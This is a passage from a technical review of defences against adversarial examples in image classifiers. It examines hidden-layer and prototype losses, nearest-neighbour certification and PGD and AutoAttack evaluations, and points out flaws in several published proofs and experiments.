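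$$\mathrm{MI}(X^{+}, x') \;\geq\; \ln(C-1) - L_{\text{ask}}.$$

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so a loss near zero would mean at least about 2.2 nats (ln 9). They take this as a reason to expect protection even against attacks whose form the defender does not know.

Their proof treats the loss as the score in a guessing game. A player sees the attacked truck and $C$ candidate references. One candidate comes from $p(X|x')$, the distribution of references that go with this image, and the other $C-1$ come from $p(X)$, the distribution of references in general. The player has to pick out the one that goes with the image. The best possible rule scores each candidate in proportion to $r(X) = p(X|x')/p(X)$, so no network can get its loss below

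$$L^{*} = \mathbb{E}\,\ln\Big[1 + \frac{1}{r(X^{+})}\sum_{c \neq y} r(X_c)\Big].$$

The average of $r$ over candidates from $p(X)$ is 1, so Wang and colleagues replace the sum with $C-1$. They then drop the 1 inside the logarithm, which can only lower the expression. This leaves $\ln(C-1)$ minus the average of $\ln r(X^{+})$, and that average is the mutual information.

Replacing the sum is an approximation that makes the expression too high, because the logarithm is concave and averaging inside it gives a value at least as large as averaging outside it. A lower bound on the approximate expression therefore need not be a lower bound on $L^{*}$. Wang and colleagues note that the approximation improves with more classes or references, but with ten classes the sum has only nine terms.

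This gap can be closed. Wang and colleagues follow the proof for InfoNCE, a loss from self-supervised learning. The step is common in informal derivations of InfoNCE, and *MInCo* (2025) uses it too, but *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) derives the InfoNCE bound without it. The rigorous version is slightly stronger, because it has $\ln C$ where Wang and colleagues have $\ln(C-1)$.

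A more serious problem is that the ASK loss draws the other candidates only from the other classes, whereas in the game they come from the whole distribution of references, including the attacked image's own class. The mismatch shows up when each class has $K$ references, for which Wang and colleagues replace $C-1$ with $K(C-1)$ in the bound. With $K = 5$ and ten classes, a loss near zero would then imply that the attacked image and its reference share at least ln 45, or 3.81 nats, of information. But the references used in training are random images of the right class. They have only the label in common with the attacked image and can share at most 2.30 nats with it, so the extended bound is false for the sampling that the defence uses.

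The ASK loss is the cross-entropy of a classifier whose outputs are the class shares $S_c / \sum_j S_j$, which gives a simpler guarantee. With a fixed reference set and equally common classes, the attacked image carries at least $\ln C - L_{\text{ask}}$ nats of information about its label. This is an instance of the Barber–Agakov bound, which *On Mutual Information in Contrastive Learning for Visual Representations* (2020) uses as the starting point for deriving InfoNCE.

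### Information without accuracy

Even a correct bound on information doesn't limit the error rate. Suppose an attacked truck has 45% of its total similarity with trucks, 46% with automobiles, and the remaining 9% with the other eight classes. Its loss is −ln 0.45, or 0.80. If every attacked image were like this, all of them would be misclassified, yet the bound of Wang and colleagues would still give at least 2.20 − 0.80 = 1.40 nats of mutual information, out of a possible 2.30.

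Wang and colleagues consider an attacker who tries to reduce the mutual information to zero, which by their bound would need a loss of at least 2.20, but an attacker who only wants a wrong label can succeed at a much lower loss.

A network's output can carry all the information about the true label even when its accuracy is zero, as an experiment in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023) shows. Su, Zhang and colleagues attacked ordinary networks so that images of class 1 were classified as class 2, images of class 2 as class 3 and so on, with the last class wrapping round to the first. The attack succeeded every time, but anyone who knew the pattern could recover each true label by counting back one.

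This kind of relabelling doesn't change mutual information, because no invertible transformation does. In *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) built networks that were invertible by design, so every setting of the weights preserved all the information. They then trained one to make its output as hard as possible for a linear classifier to use. On halves of handwritten digits, a linear classifier got about 85% right from raw pixels and did worse from this output. They also found that estimators giving looser bounds on mutual information could produce better representations than those giving tighter ones. These results make it doubtful that mutual information explains why losses of this family work when they do.

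The proposition also does not support the claim about unknown attacks, because it concerns attacked images that follow one given distribution. A different attack produces a different distribution, and a low loss under the attack used in training does not limit the loss under another.

### From a low loss to a low error rate

The ASK loss does give a bound on errors, by a shorter route than mutual information. Define the *soft vote* as the class with the largest total similarity $S_c$. If the soft vote is wrong, some other class has at least as large a share as the image's own. Two shares can't both exceed one half, so the own class has at most one half and the loss is at least ln 2, or 0.693. An image whose loss stays below 0.693 under every allowed perturbation is therefore safe. The loss is never negative, so averaging over images gives

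$$\Pr\big[\text{some } \delta \in \mathcal{S} \text{ makes the soft vote wrong}\big] \;\leq\; \frac{1}{\ln 2}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L_{\text{ask}}(x+\delta)\Big].$$

If the true worst-case loss averages 0.2, an attacker can succeed on at most 29% of images. At 0.07 the limit is about 10%, and at 0.693 or above the bound guarantees nothing. An image with a high loss can still be classified correctly. For example, a truck image with 30% of its similarity on trucks and about 8% on each of the nine other classes has a loss of 1.20, but the soft vote still gets it right.

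This guarantee is real, but it doesn't favour hidden-layer training over ordinary adversarial training, whose worst-case cross-entropy gives the same bound for the network's usual output. That bound holds because a softmax output can only be wrong if the correct label has a probability of at most one half. The ASK loss extends the bound to a vote at a hidden layer.

The bound also doesn't certify any network trained this way, because it depends on the true maximum loss over all perturbations, and PGD finds only a lower estimate of that maximum. Suppose PGD reaches an average loss of 0.2 and the defender concludes that attacks succeed on at most 29% of images. If the true maxima average 0.6, the correct limit is 87%. A weak attack in training or testing therefore makes the guarantee look stronger.

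The deployed classifier also differs from the soft vote used in training, because a DkNN counts its neighbours equally while the soft vote gives more weight to closer ones. In the earlier example with five reference trucks, two of them very close to the image, and five automobiles at a middling distance, trucks have 89% of the total similarity and the loss is 0.12. But the five nearest neighbours are two trucks and three automobiles, so the DkNN's hard vote outputs "automobile". The two votes agree when k = 1 and the reference set holds the nearest stored example of each class. Training also differs from deployment in using random reference batches in place of the stored examples.

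Finally, the average must be taken over the images the classifier will be used on, but training minimises it over the training set. Su and colleagues found that test images clustered less tightly than training images, and that the difference was larger after adversarial training than after ordinary training.

### Keeping the classes apart

Mustafa and colleagues start from the set of hidden representations that an attacker can reach from an image:

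$$\mathcal{P}_\epsilon(x) = \{\,F(x+\delta) : \delta \in \mathcal{S}\,\}.$$

They call this set the image's adversarial polytope, although it may have curved edges and need not be convex. They argue that attacks are easier when the sets for images of different classes overlap. They state two propositions, without proofs in the main text. One is that reducing the volume of the overlap lowers the attacker's success.

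This does not hold in general. The classifier's decision boundary can cut through a truck's set even if no automobile's set comes near it. For example, an attack might be able to move a truck to any point from 0 to 1 on a line, and an automobile to any point from 3 to 4. If the boundary lies at 0.5, the sets do not overlap, but the attack on the truck succeeds. Volume is also a poor measure of overlap. In a layer with more values than the 3,072 in the input, the reachable set has zero volume, like a sheet of paper in a room, so the measured overlap is zero for every network.

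Their other proposition is more useful. Let $\lambda$ be the largest distance from the centre of such a set to its convex outer boundary, and let $m$ be the smallest distance between two samples of different classes. They conclude that if $m > 2\lambda$, the classifier's decision boundary is robust within the budget.

This works for the stored samples if the classifier uses a nearest-neighbour rule and the clean representation is the centre. An attacked truck is at most λ from its clean version and more than λ from every automobile, so its nearest neighbour is still a truck. For λ = 1.5 and $m = 4$, these distances are at most 1.5 and at least 2.5. The result does not extend automatically to a new photograph, which has no stored clean version, or to the softmax output, whose boundary can be anywhere.

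To use the proposition, a defender would have to verify both λ and $m$. λ is the largest movement that any allowed perturbation can cause at any image, so finding it requires searching the same huge set that makes true robust accuracy hard to compute. PGD again gives only a lower bound, which makes the condition look easier to meet. The prototype loss does not include λ, and it acts on distances to class centres and on averages, whereas the margin $m$ depends on the single closest pair of images.

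Su and colleagues' study of *neural collapse* is a good test of whether separation is enough by itself, because neural collapse produces nearly ideal clusters. It appears when ordinary training continues long after the network labels every training image correctly. In the second-to-last layer, all the images of a class gather around one point, and the class centres spread out as evenly as possible. With ten classes, every pair of centres ends up about 96 degrees apart as seen from their common mean.

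Su and colleagues trained VGG and ResNet18 networks to this state on CIFAR-10. Random noise with a standard deviation of 8 barely disturbed the clusters. PGD with a budget of 8 reduced accuracy to zero, and the attacked images landed close in angle to the centre of a wrong class rather than in the empty space between clusters. They call this "cluster leaping".

Networks trained with adversarial training also formed tight clusters, but attacked training images stayed near the centres of their own classes. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, produced robust networks that lacked this pattern, with classes roughly ten times less compact by the measures Su and colleagues used. Tight, evenly spaced clusters are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for robustness.

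Alqithami (2026) proves in *CÆNL* that clustering the representations of clean images by class cannot alone guarantee robustness. The proof uses two-pixel images with values from 0 to 1, where the first pixel is 0.25 in one class and 0.75 in the other. Each network predicts the class from the sign of a single feature. In one network, this feature falls linearly as the first pixel rises and crosses zero at 0.5, so an attacker has to change the pixel by 0.25. Another network adds a narrow spike just above each image's first-pixel value, where the feature takes the opposite sign. The spikes are zero at the images, so both networks have the same representations, outputs and loss on all the clean data. Raising the first pixel by half a spike's width flips every predicted label in the second network, and the spikes can be arbitrarily narrow.

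A defender could not distinguish these networks using anything computed from clean representations. Cosine similarities would not help either, because all the representations have length one. Alqithami's experiments with real photographs used a penalty on the spread of each class relative to the distance between classes. Accuracy was close to zero under a strong set of attacks with a budget of 8.

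Tight, well-separated clusters limit the error rate of a nearest-centre classifier on clean images. Let $d$ be the smallest distance between two class centres and $W$ the average squared distance of an image from its own class centre. An image can only be closer to a wrong centre if it is at least $d/2$ from its own. Alqithami uses this to show that the error rate is at most $4W/d^2$ when the classes are equally common. For $d = 4$ and $W = 0.4$, this bound is 10%.

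The same reasoning covers attacks if $W$ is the average, over images, of the largest squared distance an attacker can produce for each one. If attacks can raise $W$ from 0.4 to 2, the bound rises from 10% to 50%. This gives a theoretical reason to train on attacked images, as ASK-Defense does, because the bound depends on their spread. As with the ln 2 bound, the difficulty is that someone has to know the true maximum.

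Recent papers still argue that separating classes improves robustness. *3D-ANC* (2025) sets class centres at equal angles to make 3D shape recognition more robust. *CCAR* (2026) gives each class its own block of features and argues that the near-empty regions between them absorb perturbations. Whether they do depends on how far an attack moves the representation.

### Distance in the hidden layer and distance in pixels

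For a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier, a short calculation gives the movement that it can tolerate. Let $a$ be the distance from an image's representation to the nearest reference of its own class, and $b$ the distance to the nearest reference of any other class. If an attack moves the representation by $r$, its own class is at most $a + r$ away and every other class is at least $b - r$ away. The label is safe as long as $a + r < b - r$, that is, while

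$$r < \frac{b-a}{2}.$$

This works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The clean truck in the earlier example had a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the reference truck and 0.6 with the automobile. Scaling the representations to length one turns these similarities into distances of 0.447 and 0.894, so the truck keeps its label as long as its scaled representation moves by less than 0.22.

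A similar rule applies to a vote among five neighbours. Let $a_3$ be the distance to the third-nearest truck and $b_3$ the distance to the third-nearest non-truck reference. If the movement is less than $(b_3 - a_3)/2$, at most two non-truck references can be closer than the third-nearest truck, so trucks keep at least three of the five votes.

An attacker has a budget in pixels, though, and $r$ is a distance in the hidden layer. Connecting them requires a limit on the network's sensitivity. Suppose that changing every colour value by at most ε moves the representation by at most $s\varepsilon$, anywhere within the budget. The label is then safe for

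$$\varepsilon < \frac{b-a}{2s}.$$

For an ordinary classifier, Alqithami's corresponding condition is that the gap between the correct logit and each other logit must exceed ε times the sensitivity of that gap.

| Network | $a$ | $b$ | Safe movement $(b-a)/2$ | Sensitivity $s$ | Label safe for ε below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 5 | 2 | 0.2 | 10 |
| All representations multiplied by ten | 10 | 50 | 20 | 2 | 10 |
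| Classes further apart, steeper network | 1 | 9 | 4 | 0.5 | 8 |
| Same distances, flatter network | 1 | 5 | 2 | 0.1 | 20 |

The second row confirms that scaling up the representations does not improve the guarantee. In the third row, training doubles the safe movement but weakens the guarantee. In the last row, the guarantee doubles even though the clusters are unchanged.

Cosine similarity rules out plain scaling, but the network can still become steeper. Only training on attacked images discourages steepness, and only at the perturbations that the training attack finds.

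A defender who wants a proof could build the network so that $s$ has a known limit. Lipschitz-based certification, named after the constant that bounds a function's sensitivity, takes this approach. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) cites a method, LipNeXt, that scales it to models with a billion parameters. ASK-Defense and the prototype loss include no such limit.

Margins may still be informative without a proof. For networks already trained for robustness, *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) tests whether ranking images by the margin between logits gives the same order as ranking them by estimated distance to the nearest adversarial example. The comparison could help identify the most vulnerable images, but according to the paper, the relationship may break down as a network approaches neural collapse.

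### Nearest neighbours in a fixed space

Much stronger results are possible when a classifier measures distances directly between inputs, because the distances don't depend on a network that may be sensitive to small input changes. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, studied how two-class kNN behaves as the number of training examples $n$ grows. They define an input's robustness radius as the distance to the closest input with a different predicted label.

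For a fixed k, they prove that this radius shrinks to zero as the data grow, wherever inputs at the same place can belong to either class. Suppose that 10% of the examples in some region belong to the minority class, and k = 5. In about one in 117 groups of five neighbours, most will belong to the minority class. As the data get denser, more groups fit into any given area, and one with the wrong majority is likely to lie very close to any input. Clean accuracy hardly suffers, because few inputs have such a group as their nearest neighbours by chance, but an attacker can search for nearby points that do.

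kNN can be both accurate and robust in the interior of regions where the label is certain. This supports class clustering in one respect, because a hidden layer that mixes trucks with automobiles has uncertain regions even when every photograph is easy to label, and a loss that separates the classes removes those regions. The robustness gained is to movements in the hidden layer.

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri also prove that kNN approaches the robustness of the best possible classifier (the one that always picks the likelier label) if k grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{dn\ln n}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $n$ the number of training examples. Ignoring constants, kNN on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images with 3,072 input values each, would need a k of about 41,000, although each class has only 5,000 images. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri call values of k this large too high for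 practical use, and leave open whether k has to grow this fast. The theorem has little bearing on a DkNN with k = 5 or 75.

Their practical alternative deletes training examples until no two from different classes are within a chosen distance of each other, keeping those whose neighbourhood clearly supports their label. It then classifies each input by its single nearest neighbour. With enough data, the guaranteed robustness radius is close to the chosen distance for inputs in dense regions well inside one class. Deleting examples increases $b$, as the hidden-layer losses do, but it leaves the space unchanged. Retraining a network to increase $b$ can also increase the sensitivity.

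Later work turned to proofs about individual inputs. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, certify classifiers that assign an input to the class of its nearest prototype, with several learned prototypes per class. They prove the $(b-a)/2$ bound for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, extending a result by Saralajew and colleagues from 2020, and then improve on it. With ordinary straight-line distance, the boundary between two prototypes is a flat surface halfway between them. If the prototypes are a distance $D$ apart, an input is exactly

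$$\frac{b^2-a^2}{2D} = \frac{b-a}{2}\cdot\frac{a+b}{D}$$

from that surface. Since $D$ is never more than $a+b$, this is at least as good as the simple bound. With prototypes at (0, 0) and (4, 0), an input at (1, 2) is exactly 1 from the boundary, and the simple bound gives 0.68.

The difference can be large. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Voráček and Hein used 400 prototypes per class and measured perturbations by their straight-line length, with pixels running from 0 to 1. The simple bound certified an average radius of 0.39, while the true average was 1.99. Their improved bound, which also accounts for the limits on pixel values, reached 1.96 and was fast enough to compute during training.

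The resulting classifier had a clean accuracy of 97.3%. Proofs that don't rely on PGD show that it classified 85.8% of test digits correctly under any attack that changes each pixel by up to about 25 on the 0–255 scale, compared with at least 78.3% for a plain 1-nearest-neighbour classifier.

Pixel distances work better for digits on a plain background than for photographs. On CIFAR-10, a prototype classifier using pixel distances had a clean accuracy of only 48.6%. Voráček and Hein instead measured distance between the hidden representations of AlexNet, an image network, with its weights fixed. Clean accuracy rose to 80.3%, and they certified 40.5% of test images against any change up to a set distance in this feature space. An earlier network trained to resist the same kind of change had 9.8% accuracy under attack, with no proven guarantee.

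They then attacked the classifier with ordinary pixel budgets. Accuracy fell to 49% at a budget of 1, 23% at 2, 2% at 4 and 0% at 8. The certificates remain valid because they cover only movements up to the certified distance in feature space, and AlexNet turns pixel changes of 8 or less into movements beyond that distance.

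## Tests with attacks on the network's ordinary output

The worst-case loss is not known from theory, so the case for hidden-layer losses rests mostly on experiments. The most common experiment runs PGD on the cross-entropy of the network's softmax output, without using the reference images, the prototypes or the votes.

An attack on the softmax output at least targets what decides the label when the network classifies by softmax, as Mustafa and colleagues' network does and one trained with ASK-Defense can. If a nearest-neighbour vote decides the label instead, the attack targets something the classifier doesn't use, so high accuracy under the attack is much weaker evidence that the defence works.

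These tests can isolate the effect of a loss. A researcher trains the same network with and without the loss, using the same data, schedule and training budget, and runs the same attack on both versions. If accuracy under attack rises from 45% to 50%, the loss accounts for the five points, apart from random variation between training runs. But accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on the network's true robustness, and the loss may just have made adversarial examples harder for PGD to find. An attacker who knows about the loss would search differently, and the test doesn't measure how often that attacker would succeed.

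### ASK-Defense under PGD

Wang and colleagues compared the softmax outputs of networks trained in three ways: with plain adversarial training, with the soft nearest neighbour loss added at the fourth block, and with ASK-Defense. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly under PGD.

| Dataset and budget | Adversarial training | With soft nearest neighbour loss | ASK-Defense |
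|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 4 | 58.34 | 59.2 | 65.94 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 6 | 43.53 | 43.9 | 52.72 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | 31.65 | 30.9 | 40.36 |
| Imagenette, ε = 4 | 49.1 | 50.5 | 55.2 |
| Imagenette, ε = 6 | 32.3 | 34.9 | 40.2 |
| Imagenette, ε = 8 | 19.6 | 23.1 | 29.9 |

ASK-Defense beats plain adversarial training by 6 to 10 percentage points in every row. The soft nearest neighbour loss has almost the same formula and acts at the same layer, yet on CIFAR-10 it changes the result by less than one point. Pulling each class together at a hidden layer therefore can't fully explain the improvement. ASK-Defense also attacks that layer during training, which may account for the difference.

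The comparison is hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues do not state the budget used to train ASK-Defense. They trained the baseline with a budget of 4 on CIFAR-10 and 2 on Imagenette, then tested it at up to 8. If ASK-Defense was trained with the same budget, the gain comes from the ASK loss and its extra attack, but if its budget was larger, some of the gain comes from that, because training against larger perturbations usually helps a network withstand them. This second explanation is weakest for the result at ε = 4 on CIFAR-10, where the baseline was trained with exactly that budget and still trails by 7.6 points.

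Clean accuracy would help indicate the training budget, because a larger budget usually lowers it. Wang and colleagues write only that ASK-Defense has no appreciable loss of clean accuracy. Three of them, Wang, Chen and Hero (2021), give a figure for what looks like the same baseline in *Deep Adversarially-Enhanced k-Nearest Neighbors*. That baseline, also a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4, had a clean accuracy of 85.56%. Its accuracy under PGD at ε = 8 was 31.62%, almost exactly the 31.65% in the table.

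The confidence intervals are about ±0.2 points over ten trials, though Wang and colleagues don't say whether they trained a new network for each trial. The choice of the 10,000 test images alone adds an uncertainty of about one point, which is still far less than the gap. A baseline trained at ε = 8 would be more informative than further trials.

### The prototype loss, layer by layer

Mustafa and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 networks with ten steps of PGD and a budget of 0.03, or about 7.7 on the 0–255 scale. A ResNet-110 with ordinary training was 0.01% accurate under this attack. Adding the prototype loss alone raised this to 27.2% and barely changed clean accuracy, which went from 90.80% to 90.45%. Combining the prototype loss with PGD adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 46.7%.

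They also applied the loss at different stages of the network, again without adversarial training. The stages in this table are successive groups of layers, and stage 5 is the last one before the output.

| Stages with the prototype loss | Clean accuracy (%) | Single-step attack (%) | PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.80 | 21.40 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 74.30 | 23.71 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 81.92 | 30.96 | 8.04 |
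| 3 | 88.75 | 33.74 | 10.47 |
| 4 | 90.51 | 39.90 | 11.90 |
| 5 | 91.11 | 47.02 | 13.56 |
| 4 and 5 | 90.63 | 55.36 | 20.70 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 90.45 | 67.71 | 27.23 |

The loss works better at later stages, and adding stage 4 and then stage 3 to stage 5 gains about seven points each time. At stage 1 it gives no protection and lowers clean accuracy by 16 points, presumably because such early features can't separate the classes. Output attacks are good for controlled comparisons like this one. However, the formula includes a cross-entropy loss at each auxiliary branch, while the pseudocode adds only the prototype loss. If the experiments followed the formula, the extra cross-entropy may account for part of the gain.

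Mustafa and colleagues give no result for the same ResNet-110 with PGD adversarial training alone, so the 46.7% figure has no such control. Instead, they compare their networks with Mądry and colleagues' network at a budget of 0.02. Mądry's network kept 48.5% accuracy, the prototype loss alone 39.3%, and the prototype loss with adversarial training 58.5%. On this evidence, the prototype loss is no substitute for adversarial training. It is less clear whether it adds ten points to adversarial training, because the networks and training procedures also differed.

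The attack was also weak. Each of its ten steps was a tenth of the budget, so a colour value could move by at most 7.7 in total. PGD starts from a random point, and a value that starts 4 below the original would need to move 11.7 to reach the upper edge of the budget. About half the values start on the wrong side of the original, so the attack could not use its full budget on them.

Two other results should make a reader cautious. Without adversarial training, accuracy was 67.7% under the single-step attack and 27.2% under PGD. A gap of 40 points suggests that the gradient changes direction a great deal within the budget, in which case ten small steps may also miss much of what is there. And adversarial training raised clean accuracy to 91.89%, above that of the ordinary network, when it usually lowers it. (For VGG16, Wang, Chen and Hero report a fall from 92.24% to 85.56%.)

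Mustafa and colleagues checked for gradient masking. They found that PGD reduced accuracy more than the single-step attack, that white-box attacks reduced it more than black-box ones, and that accuracy fell to zero as the allowed perturbation grew. They also attacked the sum of the cross-entropy and prototype losses, which lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy only from 46.7% to 44.75%. But that attack used the same iterative method, and a better loss can't make up for steps that are too short. Other researchers later used stronger attacks and got far lower accuracies.

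### What a hidden-layer loss adds to adversarial training

Better-controlled experiments tend to find smaller gains. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Local and Global Compactness* (Bui, Le and colleagues, 2020) adds loss terms to adversarial training at one late hidden layer. A local term pulls each attacked image towards its clean original. A global term pulls images of the same class together and pushes different classes apart, with the push weighted about a hundredth as much as the pull. Further terms encourage decision boundaries to run through the gaps between clusters.

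On MNIST, adversarial training alone gave 88.1% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD with a budget of about 83. Adding the local term raised this to 91.43%. The global term, which clusters classes, then added about three points, bringing accuracy to 94.52%, and the boundary terms raised it to 94.96%.

The CIFAR-10 tests used 20 steps of PGD, with a perturbation budget of about 8, against two networks. They also included a multi-targeted attack, which aims at each wrong label in turn and succeeds if any attempt does.

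| Network and attack | Adversarial training (%) | With all added terms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, PGD | 33.12 | 37.67 |
| Small network, multi-targeted | 18.73 | 22.58 |
| ResNet, PGD | 44.08 | 44.72 |
| ResNet, multi-targeted | 41.20 | 41.43 |

The same terms add four or five points on the small network and less than one on the ResNet. The small network overfits badly (with ordinary training it reached 98% on training images and 75% on test images), so the terms may be helping it generalise more than they change how it responds to attacks. The terms did add 2.65 points on the ResNet under both attacks when Bui and colleagues combined them with TRADES instead of ordinary adversarial training, although the TRADES baseline was lower.

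The multi-targeted attack nearly halves the small network's accuracy without using knowledge of the hidden-layer terms. Ordinary PGD missed many adversarial examples even on a network with plain adversarial training.

Wu, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *THAT*, ran a similar comparison on the full ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images. Their method, Two Head Adversarial Training, gives a network two output heads. One classifies the image, and the other produces a list of 128 numbers. A contrastive loss pulls an attacked image's list towards the one that a separate, fixed network gives to the clean original, and pushes it away from the lists of 32,768 randomly chosen images. With 1,000 classes, about 33 of those images will share the attacked image's class, so the loss brings each image closer to its own clean version but does little to group images of the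 same class.

They attacked the classification head with a budget of 16, aiming each time at a random wrong label. After 1,000 steps, a 152-layer ResNet with standard adversarial training kept 42.14% accuracy, and the full method kept 44.22%. Removing only the contrastive loss gave 42.78%, so that loss added about 1.4 points. These accuracies would be lower if the attacker could aim for any wrong label, since a network with 1,000 classes is much harder to push towards one particular label.

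Wu and colleagues also show that a short attack can overstate a network's robustness. They trained one network adversarially with a penalty for differences between the probabilities on clean and attacked images. Its accuracy was 14.13% after ten steps of PGD and 0.00% after 1,000. The full method's accuracy fell less, but still by about ten points, from 54.69% to 44.22%. Mustafa and colleagues stopped at ten steps, as did Wang, Chen and Hero.

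### Nearest-neighbour votes on attacked images

Papernot and McDaniel expected neighbours in the hidden layers to reveal an attack on the softmax output. Wang, Chen and Hero tested this with a DkNN that votes at the third and fourth blocks of a normally trained VGG16. Its accuracy was 91.78% on clean CIFAR-10 images. Under ten steps of PGD on the softmax output, with ε = 8, its accuracy fell to 0.06%, the same as that of the softmax output.

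The attack only raised the loss at the network's output and didn't target the vote, but this was enough to move the representations at both blocks among those of another class. The result doesn't rule out protection from earlier layers. Accuracy under attack was higher when the vote used shallower layers, though those layers were less accurate on clean images. On MNIST, the DkNN's accuracy under attack was again 0.06%, this time with a budget of 80.

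Their own classifier, called DAEkNN, changes two things. It runs on an adversarially trained network, and it compares each image with two sets of stored examples: the clean training images and versions of them that PGD has already attacked. Each set holds its own kNN vote at each layer. If $d_b$ is the distance to the clean neighbours and $d_a$ the distance to the attacked ones, the vote among attacked examples gets the weight

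$$\omega_a = \frac{e^{d_b}}{e^{d_a} + e^{d_b}},$$

and the vote among clean examples gets the rest. Closer neighbours therefore count for more. With $d_b = 2$ and $d_a = 1$, the attacked set has 73% of the weight. The formula has no temperature, so the weights depend on the scale of the representations.

The idea is that an attacked test image may resemble other attacked images more than it resembles clean ones. Wang, Chen and Hero tested the two changes separately on CIFAR-10, again using PGD to attack the softmax output.

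| Classifier | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DkNN on a normally trained network | 91.78 | 0.06 |
| The same, with attacked examples stored too | 85.96 | 13.1 |
| DkNN on an adversarially trained network | 79.9 | 46.66 |
| Both changes (DAEkNN) | 78.44 | 50.48 |
| Softmax output of the adversarially trained network | 85.56 | 31.62 |

Adversarial training brings most of the gain. Storing attacked examples adds only 3.8 points when the network is adversarially trained, compared with 13 points when it is normally trained. For the normally trained network, Wang, Chen and Hero had to use a smaller perturbation for the stored examples (2 instead of 8), because such a network can no longer identify the class under larger ones.

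The 15-point difference between the vote (46.66%) and the softmax output (31.62%) is more surprising, because both classifiers use the same adversarially trained network. The hidden layers may be harder to attack, or the vote may only look better because PGD targeted the softmax. This experiment can't separate these explanations, but an attack on the vote could.

Wu and colleagues found the opposite on ImageNet. They classified each attacked image by a vote of its 50 nearest training images, comparing the output of the contrastive head with stored representations of clean images. The vote was 35.38% accurate after ten steps of PGD, 29.24% after 30 and 27.67% after 500. The classification head, which the attack targeted, was 54.69% accurate after ten steps, 19 points better than the vote. The vote may be a weaker classifier to begin with, but without its accuracy on clean images, it is unclear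 how much of the gap comes from the attack.

Their network without adversarial training, which also had a contrastive head, behaved more as Papernot and McDaniel would have expected. Under attack, the accuracy of its softmax output fell from 78.89% to 0.66%, while the nearest-neighbour vote was still 15.08% accurate after ten steps and 10.71% after 500. Wu and colleagues conclude that nearest-neighbour methods are more resistant to PGD than softmax. This is true of that network when PGD attacks the softmax output, but DkNN on VGG16 had no such advantage, and neither experiment tested an attack on the vote itself.

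### Projection removal, and a stronger attack

In recent work with the same aim, designers usually add AutoAttack to their PGD tests. AutoAttack is Croce and Hein's fixed set of attacks, which includes PGD variants that adjust their own step sizes and a search that needs no gradients. The defence fails on an image if any of these attacks succeeds. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) summarises how 49 published deterministic defences fared when Croce and Hein re-tested them this way. Accuracy was lower than the designers had reported in all but one case, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and by more than 30 in eight. AutoAttack is better than PGD at attacking the output, but it doesn't adapt to a defence's hidden-layer loss either.

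Singh, Subramanyam and colleagues (2025), in *Nearest Neighbor Projection Removal Adversarial Training*, try to remove from each image whatever it shares with its closest rival. During training, they take the logits $z$ of an attacked image and find the nearest image of another class in the same batch, with logits $z^*$. They then correct the logits before computing the loss:

$$\tilde z = z - \lambda\,\frac{\langle z, z^*\rangle}{\|z\|^2}\, z.$$

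They correct the clean image's logits in the same way and train on both.

The printed formula subtracts a multiple of $z$ from $z$ itself, so it only rescales $z$. Removing the projection onto the neighbour would require subtracting a multiple of $z^*$ instead. Suppose a truck has logits of 4 for "truck" and 3 for "automobile", and its nearest automobile has 3 and 4. At full strength (λ = 1), removing the projection onto the automobile would leave 1.12 and −0.84, widening the gap between the truck's logits from 1 to 1.96. The printed formula leaves 0.16 and 0.12, shrinking the gap to 0.04. At λ = 0.001, the value that Singh and colleagues use, the formula multiplies the truck's logits by 0.999.

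This is probably more than a misprint, because their theoretical argument depends on it. To prove that the correction lowers the last layer's sensitivity, they treat the correction as multiplying that layer's weights by a number below one. But shrinking all the logits by the same factor leaves every predicted label unchanged, so the lower sensitivity doesn't make the network more robust by itself. Any benefit would have to come from how the network learns to compensate.

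The CIFAR-10 results, for a ResNet-18 with ε = 8, compare the method with several variants of adversarial training. MART gives more weight to images that the network misclassifies, and squeeze training also uses perturbations that lower the loss.

| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD, 20 steps (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 82.78 | 51.30 | 47.63 |
| TRADES | 82.41 | 52.76 | 49.37 |
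| MART | 80.70 | 54.02 | 47.49 |
| Squeeze training | 83.10 | 54.62 | 50.50 |
| Projection removal | 81.26 | 54.82 | 49.14 |

Projection removal has the highest accuracy under PGD but falls behind squeeze training and TRADES under AutoAttack. MART beats plain adversarial training by 2.7 points under PGD but is slightly worse under AutoAttack. On a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, projection removal again has the highest accuracy under PGD, at 58.40%, but its 51.33% under AutoAttack is below both TRADES (52.94%) and squeeze training (53.54%). On CIFAR-100, a version of the dataset with 100 classes, projection removal has the highest AutoAttack accuracy, at 26.31%, compared with 25.82% for the runner-up.

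Singh and colleagues built their method on MART, so MART is the natural baseline. On CIFAR-10, their method beats it by 0.8 points under PGD and 1.65 under AutoAttack. It is uncertain how much of this gain comes from the correction, because they tried values of λ from 0.0001 to 0.1 but not zero. Accuracy under PGD stayed between 54.14% and 54.82% across that thousandfold range.

They also measured how well the classes separated, using attacked images from ten CIFAR-100 classes. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is near zero when clusters overlap, rose from −0.008 to 0.009. The ratio of the spread between classes to the spread within them rose from 0.13 to 0.46. The classes still overlapped heavily, so if the correction improves robustness, it does so without producing the distinct clusters that motivate the method.

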